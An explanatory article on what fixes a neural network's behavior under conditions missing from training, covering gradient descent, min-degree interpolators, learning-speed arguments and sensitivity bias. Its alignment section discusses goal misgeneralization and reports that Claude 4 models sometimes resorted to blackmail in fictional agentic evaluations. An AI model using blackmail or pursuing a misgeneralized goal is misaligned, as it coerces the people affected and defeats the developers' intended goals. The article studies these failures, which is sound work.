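# What fixes a neural network's behavior under conditions never present in training

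## What training leaves undetermined

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network returns an output for any input it can receive, even one unlike any of the examples. For instance, an image classifier trained only on daylight photographs still assigns a label to a photograph of a street at night. Darkness is an unseen condition here, meaning a feature value or context that never occurs in the training data but can occur later. The examples do not determine the network's behavior under such a condition, and researchers disagree about what does.

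The problem is harder than ordinary generalization, which concerns new examples of a familiar kind. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that classical statistical learning theory treats training examples and later cases as independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, a learner that chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions and succeeds on a large enough sample will probably succeed on new cases. An unseen condition violates the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

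### How gradient descent changes weights

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. A common choice is the squared difference between the two. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

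new weight = old weight − step size × gradient entry

It then recomputes the gradient and repeats, often for many thousands of steps.

The training examples affect the weights only through the gradient. If a weight affects the output only under a condthat the examples lack, its gradient is zero at every step, so the loss never changes it. But most weights affect the output under both seen and unseen conditions, so fitting them to the examples also changes the network's behavior under unseen conditions.

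### The frozen bit

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, study about the simplest version of the problem. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. During training they hold one position, x_i, at +1 and let the others vary freely; at test time they release it. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give the resulting ambiguity a formula. If f(x) is the correct function, then every function of the form

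f(x) + (1 − x_i) D(x)

fits the training data equally well, whatever D is. When x_i = +1, the factor in brackets is zero and D drops out. When x_i = −1, the factor is 2, and the function departs from f by 2D(x), which can be anything at all.

An interpolator is any function that matches the training data exactly. Suppose a network has ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and one of them, x_i, is frozen at +1 during training. The 512 strings with x_i = −1 remain unseen, and in the words of the 2024 paper, "all bets are off" on them. If the outputs are also +1 or −1, there are 2^512 interpolators, or about 10^154. More data of the same kind would not reduce this number, because the count already assumes that training covered every string with x_i = +1.

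The missing condition can also be a combination of values that each appear in training. Suppose three people vote for (x_i = +1) or against (x_i = −1), and in the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote against. Each of them often votes both ways, but (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) is zero on every training example, so a learner can add any multiple of it to the correct function without changing its output on any training example. Real data are more complicated than either case. A night photograph differs from a daylight one in many correlated ways, some of which did vary in training, and a network may respond to those.

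### A linear example

Suppose a model has three weights, b, w_1 and w_2, and predicts b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, while the correct rule is 1 + 3x_1 + 2x_2. If x_1 is always +1 in training, the training data contain only the pattern 4 + 2x_2.

The model's error on an example, e, is the prediction minus the correct value. The loss is e², and its gradient entries are 2e for b, 2e·x_1 for w_1 and 2e·x_2 for w_2. Because x_1 is always +1 in training, the entries for b and w_1 are identical. Both weights therefore change by equal amounts at every step, so b − w_1 keeps its initial value exactly. Their sum, which is the model's offset when x_1 = +1, converges to 4. When x_1 = −1, the offset is b − w_1, the one combination of the weights that training cannot change.

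Suppose b starts at 0.1 and w_1 at −0.05, with a step size of 0.1 and a gradient averaged over both values of x_2. The first step adds 0.79 to each, giving 0.89 and 0.74. Each further step closes 40% of the remaining distance between their sum and 4, and b converges to 2.075 and w_1 to 1.925. Their difference is still 0.15, as it was at initialization. The weight w_2 converges to 2, the correct value, and the model applies it whether x_1 is +1 or −1. Under the unseen condition, x_1 = −1, the constant term is b − w_1, so the model predicts 0.15 + 2x_2. The correct answer is −2 + 2x_2.

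| Weights that fit the training data | b | w_1 | Prediction at x_1 = +1 | Prediction at x_1 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 1 | 3 | 4 + 2x_2 | −2 + 2x_2 |
| Rule that ignores x_1 | 4 | 0 | 4 + 2x_2 | 4 + 2x_2 |
| Gradient descent from b = 0.1, w_1 = −0.05 | 2.075 | 1.925 | 4 + 2x_2 | 0.15 + 2x_2 |
| Gradient descent from b = 3, w_1 = −3 | 5 | −1 | 4 + 2x_2 | 6 + 2x_2 |

Abbe and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs. If b and w_i start as independent random numbers with the same mean, the unseen offset averages zero, and its spread depends only on the spread of the starting values.

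w_2 carries over only because this model has no way to make the effect of x_2 depend on x_1. A fourth term, v·x_1x_2, would allow this. In training x_1x_2 always equals x_2, so v and w_2 would receive equal updates, and w_2 − v, which is the slope on x_2 when x_1 = −1, would stay at its starting value. From a start near zero, this richer model would fit the training data perfectly but output roughly zero when x_1 = −1.

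Depth also changes the answer. As Abbe and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper, the first-layer weights from the frozen input in a fully connected linear network receive the same updates as the first-layer biases, so the difference between them again keeps its initial value. But that difference now reaches the output through later layers, which training has changed. In the 2022 paper's experiments with an eleven-input linear rule, adding layers or shrinking the starting weights moved the error toward that of a network that ignores the frozen input, shown in the second row of the table.

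### What fills the gap

Something other than the data must therefore determine the network's behavior under unseen conditions. The candidates are the architecture, the initialization, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), any explicit regularization, and any earlier training.

A large network's architecture limits which functions it can express, but not enough to determine its behavior under conditions absent from training. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Networks that flexible can represent a great many functions that fit any ordinary dataset exactly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks did well on new images, even with the usual regularizers switched off, so the training procedure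 must have favored some of these functions over others.

This tendency of a training procedure to select certain interpolators without explicit instruction is called implicit bias. The clearest case is a linear model with squared loss. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) explains that gradient descent on such a model converges to the interpolator closest to its starting point. If the weights start at zero, the path gradient descent takes leads to the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the worked example, this would be b = w_1 = 2, with a sum of squares of 8, compared with 10 for the correct rule and 16 for the rule that ignores x_1.

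The path also depends on how the architecture expresses a function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a linear problem where each coefficient is the square of a trainable number. Starting from small values and using the same data, gradient descent now favors the smallest sum of coefficients rather than the smallest sum of squares. Practical architectures show comparable differences. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues tested several on a logical task with one frozen input. A standard fully connected network and a transformer relied little on the frozen input, while another design, MLP-Mixer, gave it about as much weight as the constant term.

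Explicit regularization is a preference that the developer adds on purpose. The most familiar kind is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the shrinking factor in AdamW, a widely used optimizer, as 1 minus the product of the step size and a decay coefficient. A step size of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1 would multiply each weight by 0.9999 before the gradient-based change. If shrinking a weight would raise the loss, the gradient counteracts the decay. In the linear example, the gradient does not counteract the decay of b − w_1, so if decay applies to both weights, this unseen offset drifts toward zero. There is no principled reason to expect zero to be closer to the right value. Weight decay also balances the rates at which different layers learn, as *Towards Guided Descent*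 (2025) describes.

The distinction between explicit and implicit regularization is not sharp. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat early stopping and dropout (randomly disabling units during training) as having implicit effects, and estimate which explicit penalty would mimic them. They also note that rigorous analysis of implicit bias mostly covers simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks, so results like the nearest-interpolator theorem are only a guide to large models.

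Modern models rarely start from random weights. Each training stage begins with the weights from the previous one, so earlier training determines the initialization for later stages. The last row of the table could describe a model that started with b = 3 and w_1 = −3 after training on a previous task. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language-model version of this example. They first taught a small model two personas. One answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and the other did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on label A alone, and accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical. A persona that answered under both labels would have earned the same reward, but the model had not learned one in earlier training.

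*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a less contrived effect in maze-running agents. The agents saw one object at a time in training, then chose between two in tests. Nothing in the reward constrained that choice, but the agents' preferences were still systematic, and a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from a first training stage persisted through a second stage with a different goal.

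The interpolator that training favors also need not be correct. Many explanations of implicit bias describe it as the simple one, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. In the table, for example, the rule that ignores x_1 is arguably the simplest, and it is wrong by 6 whenever x_1 = −1.

### Why it matters for alignment

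The same ambiguity arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, when two goals coincide throughout training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level could learn to seek either the coin or the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that moving the coin distinguishes the two goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals consistent with an agent's behavior in the situations it met during training. This set is analogous to the set of interpolators, with goals in place of functions.

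Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, and two sharply divergent goals lead to the same behavior there, then the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the method may return any optimal agent. Gradient descent favors some of these agents over others, and the proof does not establish which ones or how strongly.

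Such gaps occur in deployed systems. In an evaluation using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting autonomously with software tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to alignment training being almost entirely chat without tools. They hypothesize that outside chat the models reverted to patterns from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 no longer resort to blackmail in that evaluation.

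A model may also already contain a conditional branch, a mechanism that changes its behavior only when some condition holds. If the condition never occurs in training, the branch never produces an error, so the gradient never corrects it. Whether the branch then survives or fades depends partly on weight decay.

Researchers have proposed four main views of what decides a network's behavior under an unseen condition. The first is that the network converges to the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data exactly, where degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The second is that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, whose output rarely changes when a single input does. The third is that the network either extends the local rule it followed at the edge of its training data or falls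 back to a constant, the best single prediction available without using the input. The fourth is that the network reuses features, the input properties it already represents internally, and its response depends on which of them the new condition activates.

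## First view: the network picks the lowest-degree function that fits

On this view, which Abbe and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper, a network learns the lowest-degree function that fits its training data exactly. The view's main attraction is that it gives exact numerical predictions of the network's outputs under unseen conditions, even where the network gets them wrong.

Their test setting, generalization on the unseen, divides all possible inputs into a seen part and an unseen part. The researchers train the network on the whole seen part until it fits almost perfectly, then measure its error on inputs drawn uniformly from the unseen part. A shortage of seen data or a network too small to fit the rule cannot explain wrong answers there, so the remaining explanation is the training procedure's preference among functions that fit the seen data.

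### Measuring degree

Every function of ±1 inputs equals exactly one sum of products of distinct inputs, each product with its own coefficient. This sum is the function's Fourier-Walsh expansion. The coefficient of a product is the average, over all possible strings, of the function times that product. The majority vote of three voters expands to

½x_1 + ½x_2 + ½x_3 − ½x_1x_2x_3

Its degree is 3, because its last term multiplies three inputs.

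The degree profile is a finer measure that lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. For majority the profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0. Of two profiles, the smaller is the one with the smaller entry at the highest degree, and ties are broken at the next degree down. The min-degree interpolator is the function with the smallest profile among those that fit the training data. There is always exactly one, because if two different functions tied for the smallest profile, their average would also fit the data and would have a smaller profile.

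The profile matters when several functions that fit the data share the lowest degree. Suppose x_1 is frozen at +1 and the correct rule is x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4. Both x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 and x_2 + x_3x_4 fit the data with degree 2, but only x_2 + x_3x_4 is the min-degree interpolator, because it also replaces x_1x_2 with the shorter x_2. Now suppose x_1 and x_2 are equal throughout training and the output is their sum. The functions 2x_1 and x_1 + x_2 both have degree 1, but their squared coefficients add up to 4 and 2. The min-degree interpolator is therefore x_1 + x_2, which relies on both inputs equally, so their effects cancel if the inputs disagree after training.

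### Three voters

In the voting example, (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) = 0 throughout training, because voters 1 and 2 never both vote against. This rearranges to

x_1x_2 = x_1 + x_2 − 1

Multiplying both sides by x_3 gives a replacement for the only degree-3 term in the majority function: x_1x_2x_3 = x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 − x_3. Substituting it produces the min-degree interpolator,

(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 − x_1x_3 − x_2x_3)/2

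This function has degree 2 and the profile (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0). Its squared coefficients sum to 2, twice the total for majority, so the preference is for short products rather than small coefficients.

| Votes (x_1, x_2, x_3) | In training | Majority | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | yes | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, +1, −1) | yes | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | yes | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1, −1) | yes | −1 | −1 |
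| (−1, +1, +1) | yes | +1 | +1 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | yes | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1, +1) | no | −1 | +1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | no | −1 | −3 |

At (−1, −1, +1) the interpolator equals (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/2 = +1, although two of the three voters voted against. When voters 1 and 2 both vote against, the interpolator reduces to 2x_3 − 1, so its sign follows voter 3. In training, voter 3 decided the outcome whenever voters 1 and 2 disagreed, and the interpolator extends that pattern to a case where voter 3 should have no influence.

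Abbe and colleagues tested this example with 37 irrelevant inputs added and 32,768 training strings. A random features model, which trains only its last layer, learned the min-degree interpolator, and a transformer came close to it. Two other architectures learned functions with a larger share of the majority function mixed in. None of the four recovered majority, even though majority, unlike the min-degree interpolator, treats the three voters alike.

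### Two learning speeds

The reason for the bias is easiest to see in a model with just two features, x_j with coefficient a and x_ix_j with coefficient b. If x_i is always +1 in training, the two features are identical there, and only the sum a + b affects the loss. Call the correct value of that sum T. It is the effect that x_j has on the output after training. Each coefficient moves in proportion to the remaining error, but at its own speed:

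change in a = k_1(T − a − b)

change in b = k_2(T − a − b)

If both start at zero, they keep the ratio k_1 to k_2 throughout. Training stops when they add up to T, so a ends at Tk_1/(k_1 + k_2) and b at Tk_2/(k_1 + k_2). When x_i flips to −1, the feature x_ix_j changes sign, and the effect of x_j becomes

a − b = T(k_1 − k_2)/(k_1 + k_2)

If k_1 is ten times k_2, this is about 0.82T. If k_1 is three times k_2, the effect is half of T. If the speeds are equal, the effect is zero, as it was in the linear model with an added x_1x_2 term, whose weights all learned at the same rate. If a model learns the product faster than x_j alone, the effect reverses.

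In this model, x_j could stand for a kind of request and x_i for the context in which all the training took place. The coefficient a is then a general response to the request, and b is a response tied to that context. Both get the same reward in training. How far the behavior carries over to a new context depends on how much faster a grew than b. Further training on the same data does not change the ratio of a to b, and the ratio does not depend on which response the developer wanted. If the correct rule is x_ix_j, the right behavior in the new context is the opposite of the trained behavior, but a network with a large k_1 will still carry over the trained behavior.

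In a random features model, the architecture determines the learning speeds. Each feature applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to a randomly weighted sum of all d inputs, and each weight has a typical size of 1/√d. In a feature, the coefficient of a product of k inputs contains k of these weights multiplied together. Abbe and colleagues prove that the average square of this coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/d^k, and this average sets the learning speed. The model therefore learns the effect of a single input roughly d times as fast as the effect of a product of two. With a thousand inputs, and ignoring constant factors, more than 99% of the effect of x_j would carry over.

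The same arithmetic applies to the voting example. Suppose a model has all eight products of the three votes as features, including the constant, and its weights start at zero. If all the weights were learned at the same speed, the model would output zero on both unseen strings. If the speed fell tenfold with each additional input in the product, it would output +0.97 at (−1, −1, +1) and −2.31 at (−1, −1, −1), already most of the way to the +1 and −3 in the table.

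### What is proved and what is observed

The theorem for random features models covers rules that depend on a fixed number of inputs while the total number of inputs grows. It requires an activation that expresses every relevant degree strongly enough. With enough random features, gradient descent started at zero converges to the min-degree interpolator, with an error that shrinks to zero as the total number of inputs grows.

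ReLU, a standard activation that replaces negative values with zero, does not meet the requirement because it only weakly expresses products of three, five or seven inputs. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU random features model on x_0x_1x_2 + x_0x_3x_4x_5 with x_0 frozen at +1. The model replaced x_0x_1x_2 with x_1x_2, as the view predicts. But it gave x_3x_4x_5 and x_0x_3x_4x_5 equal coefficients, so these two terms would cancel if x_0 changed to -1. With a polynomial activation, the same model learned the min-degree interpolator.

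The other two theorems concern linear networks, where the only possible reduction in degree is to replace the frozen input with a constant. In a diagonal linear network, each input's coefficient is a product of several weights, one per layer. Starting these weights small enough keeps the frozen input's final coefficient below any chosen threshold. A similar result holds for fully connected linear networks with two layers, if the output weights start larger, in a specified sense, than the first-layer weights. The cause is again a difference in speed. The constant in the last layer starts learning at full rate, while the gradients of all other weights are proportional to the small starting values, so the constant absorbs most of the offset before the frozen input's weights grow. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to deeper linear networks, and their experiments with four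 layers are consistent with this.

No theorem in the paper covers transformers, so the evidence for them is experimental. Abbe and colleagues used 12-layer, 15-input encoder-only transformers, in which every position can draw on every other. They trained them on three rules, ten times each, and the learned coefficients were always very close to those of the min-degree interpolator.

One of these rules allows a precise check. It adds up all fifteen products of three neighboring inputs, with the inputs arranged in a circle, and training leaves out every string that begins with three −1s. On those strings x_0x_1x_2 equals −1, but its degree-2 replacement equals 7. This error of 8 on one string in eight gives a predicted average squared error of 8 over all strings. The transformers' measured error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9. When the researchers added a penalty for outputs that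 change when the inputs are reordered, the error fell to 0.95. So a developer who knows a symmetry of the correct rule can use it to counteract the bias.

### Where the bias weakens

Many networks end up between the min-degree interpolator and the correct rule. Abbe and colleagues use "leakage" for the share of the higher-degree solution in what the network learns. For example, if the rule is x_0x_1 and the pair (−1, −1) is missing from training, the min-degree interpolator is x_0 + x_1 − 1. It outputs −3 on the missing pair, where the correct answer is +1. With leakage α, the network outputs 4α − 3 on that pair, which has the correct sign only if α exceeds 0.75.

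Larger learning rates increase leakage in ordinary fully connected networks, but in the experiments on this rule, leakage stayed below 0.5 at every rate for which training was stable. Mean-field networks also leak. These are very wide two-layer networks whose output is an average over neurons, scaled so that the first layer changes substantially during training. Adding irrelevant inputs reduced leakage in random features models but not in mean-field or fully connected networks, which can learn to ignore such inputs.

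The random features theorem assumes that most inputs are irrelevant to the rule, and without this assumption the bias can disappear. A transformer almost recovered the correct rule when the rule was a product of four inputs, one of them frozen, and the network had no other inputs. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the min-degree solution. Abbe and colleagues also cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which the rule was a logical AND of all the inputs and transformers did not learn the min-degree interpolator. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the transformers instead learned the shortest program in a language designed to describe what transformers compute easily. Abbe and colleagues regard these as boundary cases. The bias still appears with the circular rule, which depends on all fifteen inputs, so the view can hold for rules that are not sparse.

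The limitation most relevant to current language models involves the causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. Abbe and colleagues trained causal transformers on a product of two inputs out of sixteen, with one of the two frozen, and removed the positional embeddings, which tell the network where each input sits. Leakage then depended on position. For the product x_0x_1, it was 0.55 with x_0 frozen and about zero with x_1 frozen. By the two-speed formula, leakage of 0.55 leaves −0.10 times the trained effect when the frozen input flips, so the behavior does not carry over. With positional embeddings restored, most placements showed almost no leakage, and the largest value was 0.17, which leaves about two-thirds of the effect.

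### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, asked whether the result depends on ±1 inputs. They found that it does not in what they call the small features regime, where the number of inputs stays fixed while the random first-layer weights shrink toward zero. In this regime, a random features model with a suitable polynomial activation converges to an interpolator of the lowest possible degree for any real-valued inputs. Several interpolators can share that degree, however, and the model need not learn the simplest one. When the rule was x_2² + x_2 + 1 and x_1 was fixed at 1 in training, the model still learned to depend on x_1.

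Outside that regime the bias can break in the simplest case imaginable. Let the correct output always be 1, with x_1 frozen at 1. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 1. Pushkin and colleagues prove that if the other inputs take at least three values each, an ordinary random features model with the activation (1 + z)² converges instead to

(2/5)x_1 + 3/5

If x_1 later becomes −1, the output falls from 1 to 0.2. The two-speed formula gives the same figure when the constant learns only 1.5 times as fast as x_1.

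The constant has a much larger advantage with ±1 inputs, because each square x_j² then equals 1 and adds to the constant. When the inputs take more than two values, the squares vary, and the model must cancel them to output a constant, which removes nearly all of the constant's advantage. The result also depends on the activation. In simulations with 15 inputs, the coefficient of x_1 was 0.007 with a sigmoid activation and 0.43 with ReLU.

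Transformers also departed from the min-degree solution. Pushkin and colleagues trained one to multiply x_1 and x_2, with inputs of −1, 0 or 1 and at least one of the two factors always equal to 1. The min-degree interpolator is again x_1 + x_2 − 1. At a learning rate of 0.0001 the transformer settled very close to a polynomial of degree 4,

(x_1 + x_2 − x_1² + x_1x_2 − x_2² + x_1²x_2²)/2

On these inputs this expression equals the smaller of x_1 and x_2. It fits the training data because one factor there is always 1 and the other is never larger, so the smaller factor is also the product. The rule is simple by most standards, though not when measured by degree. For two inputs of −1 it gives −1, where the correct product is +1 and the min-degree interpolator gives −3. At a tenth of that learning rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, though they too were moving away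 from the min-degree solution. In another experiment, with a constant target and inputs from −2 to 2, the transformer did learn the constant.

The theorem for ordinary random features models extends to one kind of input with more than two possible values. If each input is one of n complex numbers evenly spaced around the unit circle, the model again converges to the lowest-degree function that fits. The values +1 and −1 are the case n = 2. Integers and real numbers lack this structure, as do most measurements a network might receive. For these inputs, a function's degree is at best a rough guide to what a network will learn.

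### Longer inputs

The same bias could explain why networks trained on short problems do badly on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues study parity, the product of all the inputs, and treat the number of −1s as the length of the problem. Suppose a network learns x_1x_2x_3 from strings with at most one −1. The min-degree interpolator is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2. It is correct on all the training strings, but it outputs −3 for two −1s, where the answer is +1, and −5 for three, where the answer is −1.

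If training covers the strings with at most r values of −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them. When the target is a parity of k inputs, with k greater than r, that function's average squared error over all strings exceeds the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. With 15 inputs and r = 6, the bound is 3,003², or about nine million, although every correct answer is +1 or −1. Real networks also give some weight to higher-degree terms, so their errors need not be so large. In the paper's experiments with fully connected networks, training on strings with fewer −1s led to a smaller coefficient on the product of all the inputs and larger coefficients on products of only a few.

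Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that the measure of degree depends on the architecture. They model a short problem as one in which all later inputs are frozen at +1. A min-degree interpolator in the usual sense ignores those inputs, so it fails on every rule that depends on them. In a small example adapted from theirs, the rule is 4x_1 + 3x_2 and x_2 is frozen at +1. The usual min-degree interpolator is 4x_1 + 3. But if the architecture first combines the inputs into the single quantity 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 and can use nothing else, the simplest function that fits is five times that quantity, which is the correct rule.

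Positional embeddings have a similar effect. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, and Chen and colleagues analyze a simplified form in which only position determines the weights. With absolute embeddings, each position has its own parameters. Those for positions beyond the training length receive no useful signal, and the corresponding terms in the solution are zero. With relative embeddings, all pairs of positions at the same distance share a parameter, so a value learned on short inputs also applies to long ones. Both networks converge to a min-degree interpolator, but the building blocks that define degree differ between them.

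Chen and colleagues used this analysis to design an embedding based on distances from special symbols such as the plus sign. A transformer with that embedding, trained only on four-digit addition, reached nearly perfect accuracy on five-digit addition, while transformers with ordinary relative embeddings failed. The view can be kept in this form, but it is harder to use for prediction because one has to know which functions count as low-degree for a given architecture. Nobody has worked this out for a large language model.

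### Tests from 2026

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated the ±1 experiments with four-layer transformers and five random seeds. On the product of two inputs with (−1, −1) missing, the transformers scored 100% on seen inputs and 0% on unseen ones. On the three-voter majority, they averaged 60% on unseen inputs, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The min-degree interpolator would score 0% on the unseen inputs of the product and 50% on those of the majority, where it has the right sign only when voter 3 votes against.

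These accuracies are weaker support than they look, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the output. For the two-input product, any negative output on the missing pair scores zero. The average squared error is more informative. If the test set weights all strings equally, the min-degree interpolator would have an error of 4, but Ma and colleagues measured 1.41. An error of 1.41 corresponds to an output of about −1.4 on the missing pair, which is closer to the −1 given by the smaller of the two inputs than to the −3 that the view predicts.

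Results on a third task are closer to the min-degree prediction. The rule is a weighted sum of the three pairwise products of x_0, x_1 and x_2, and training includes only strings on which x_0x_1x_2 = +1. The min-degree interpolator would have an average squared error of 19.25 on unseen strings, and the transformers' error was 14.98, equivalent to leakage of about 0.12. Ma and colleagues used fewer layers than Abbe and colleagues, and their learning rates started at 0.001, which may account for some of the difference in results. Both sets of experiments show a preference for low degree, but its strength varies with the task and the training setup.

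Ma and colleagues also removed the bias by changing the architecture. They added a learnable attention mask that initially allows only the interactions relevant to the task. Accuracy on unseen inputs rose to 100% on both the product and majority tasks. Masks with random or zero starting values did not reliably help, so the extra parameters did not cause the improvement. Accuracy on the product task stayed at 0% when they instead set the initial query and key weights, which normally determine attention, to produce the same pattern, because training soon erased it. A weak version of the correct mask also failed on that task. The designer must know in advance which inputs should interact, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is less clear for language.

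Why transformers prefer low-degree functions is less settled than why random-feature models do. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes that higher-degree functions require larger weights and lie in more sharply curved regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the error. Transformers can express parity, so on this account the obstacle is that gradient descent has trouble finding and keeping such solutions.

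*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) appears to contradict this view, but it involves a different kind of gap in the data. Gray trained small transformers to predict rows of binary cells that evolve by a fixed local rule. In the hardest case, each new cell was the parity of three neighboring cells. Gray excluded the network's answer for one of the eight possible neighborhoods from the loss. The min-degree interpolator gets the answer for such a neighborhood wrong. But the network predicted four consecutive steps, feeding each prediction into the next, so a wrong answer for the excluded neighborhood caused errors in later cells that the loss did include.

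Some of the networks recovered the hidden entry, with up to 100% accuracy. In the initial runs of 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 succeeded. When Gray reran the failed patterns for 220 epochs, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. On a related rule with wider neighborhoods, all ten networks succeeded when gradients could flow through the whole sequence of predictions, and none did when the network predicted a single step. A separate calculation confirmed that two steps of data uniquely determine the hidden entries, but one step does not. So the hidden entry still affected the gradient even though it was missing from the labels, and only the correct rule fit all the supervised cells.

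## Second view: transformers favor functions that single inputs rarely change

The second view measures a function's simplicity by how often its output changes when a single input does, rather than by degree, which is how many inputs the function multiplies together. Researchers first studied this kind of smoothness in networks with continuous inputs, and later in transformers whose inputs are strings of symbols.

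### Slow variation comes first

Spectral bias is the tendency to learn slowly varying (low-frequency) parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

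A ReLU network's function is made of linear pieces. Rahaman and colleagues prove that its high-frequency components shrink as a power of the frequency, and that their overall size depends on the number and steepness of the pieces. Steep pieces need large weights, and gradient descent enlarges weights only gradually. It also corrects high-frequency errors more slowly than low-frequency ones. In a second experiment, small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high-frequency components much more than the low-frequency ones. They conclude that the weight settings that express high frequencies occupy little of the volume of weight space.

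The order in which a network learns components affects its output on inputs that training leaves out. A wave with 205 cycles has exactly the same value as a wave with 5 at every multiple of 1/200, so training points at those positions cannot distinguish the two. As in the two-speed model above, the component that the network learns faster, here the 5-cycle wave, ends up with most of the amplitude, so the network's output varies slowly between the points.

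The same order appeared when Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with a wave added to the correct labels. Low-frequency waves hurt performance on new images, but high-frequency waves did little harm if training stopped early, because the network had learned the true labels before it fitted the wave. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines the bias more generally, for any set of basis functions that runs from low to high frequency. The original result still appears in teaching material, including *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026).

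### From waves to symbols

Text has no values halfway between one symbol and another, so frequency in the ordinary sense does not apply. A string's nearest neighbors are the strings that differ from it in one position. Sensitivity at an input is the number of its nearest neighbors that give a different output, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes this average as the discrete counterpart of smoothness. For strings of n bits, a constant function has average sensitivity 0, a function that copies the first bit has 1, majority has roughly √n, and parity has n.

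Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a version that also covers outputs other than ±1, in which each single change counts as a quarter of the squared change in output. Average sensitivity is then an exact summary of the degree profile:

average sensitivity = sum over degrees of (degree × squared coefficients at that degree)

For the majority of three voters, this gives 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same average, since the two unanimous strings have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2.

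Functions of low degree usually have low sensitivity, but the two properties can conflict. In the voting example, the min-degree interpolator has an average sensitivity of 2.5, which is higher than majority's. The least sensitive interpolator sets its output on each unseen string to the mean of its outputs on that string's neighbors. Its outputs are +0.5 at (−1, −1, +1) and −0.5 at (−1, −1, −1), which have the same signs as the min-degree interpolator's but are closer to zero.

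The same calculation works for three of the transformer experiments described under the first view. The table compares the average squared errors that the two interpolators would produce with the errors measured by Abbe and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. The middle row averages over unseen strings, and the other two average over all strings.

| Rule, and what training left out | Lowest degree | Lowest average sensitivity | Measured |
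|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs, without (−1, −1) | 4 | 1 | 1.41 (Ma and colleagues) |
| Weighted pairwise products of three inputs, without strings whose triple product is −1 | 19.25 | 8.56 | 14.98 (Ma and colleagues) |
| Fifteen neighboring triples in a circle, without strings that begin with three −1s | 8 | 1.60 | 8.14 (Abbe and colleagues) |

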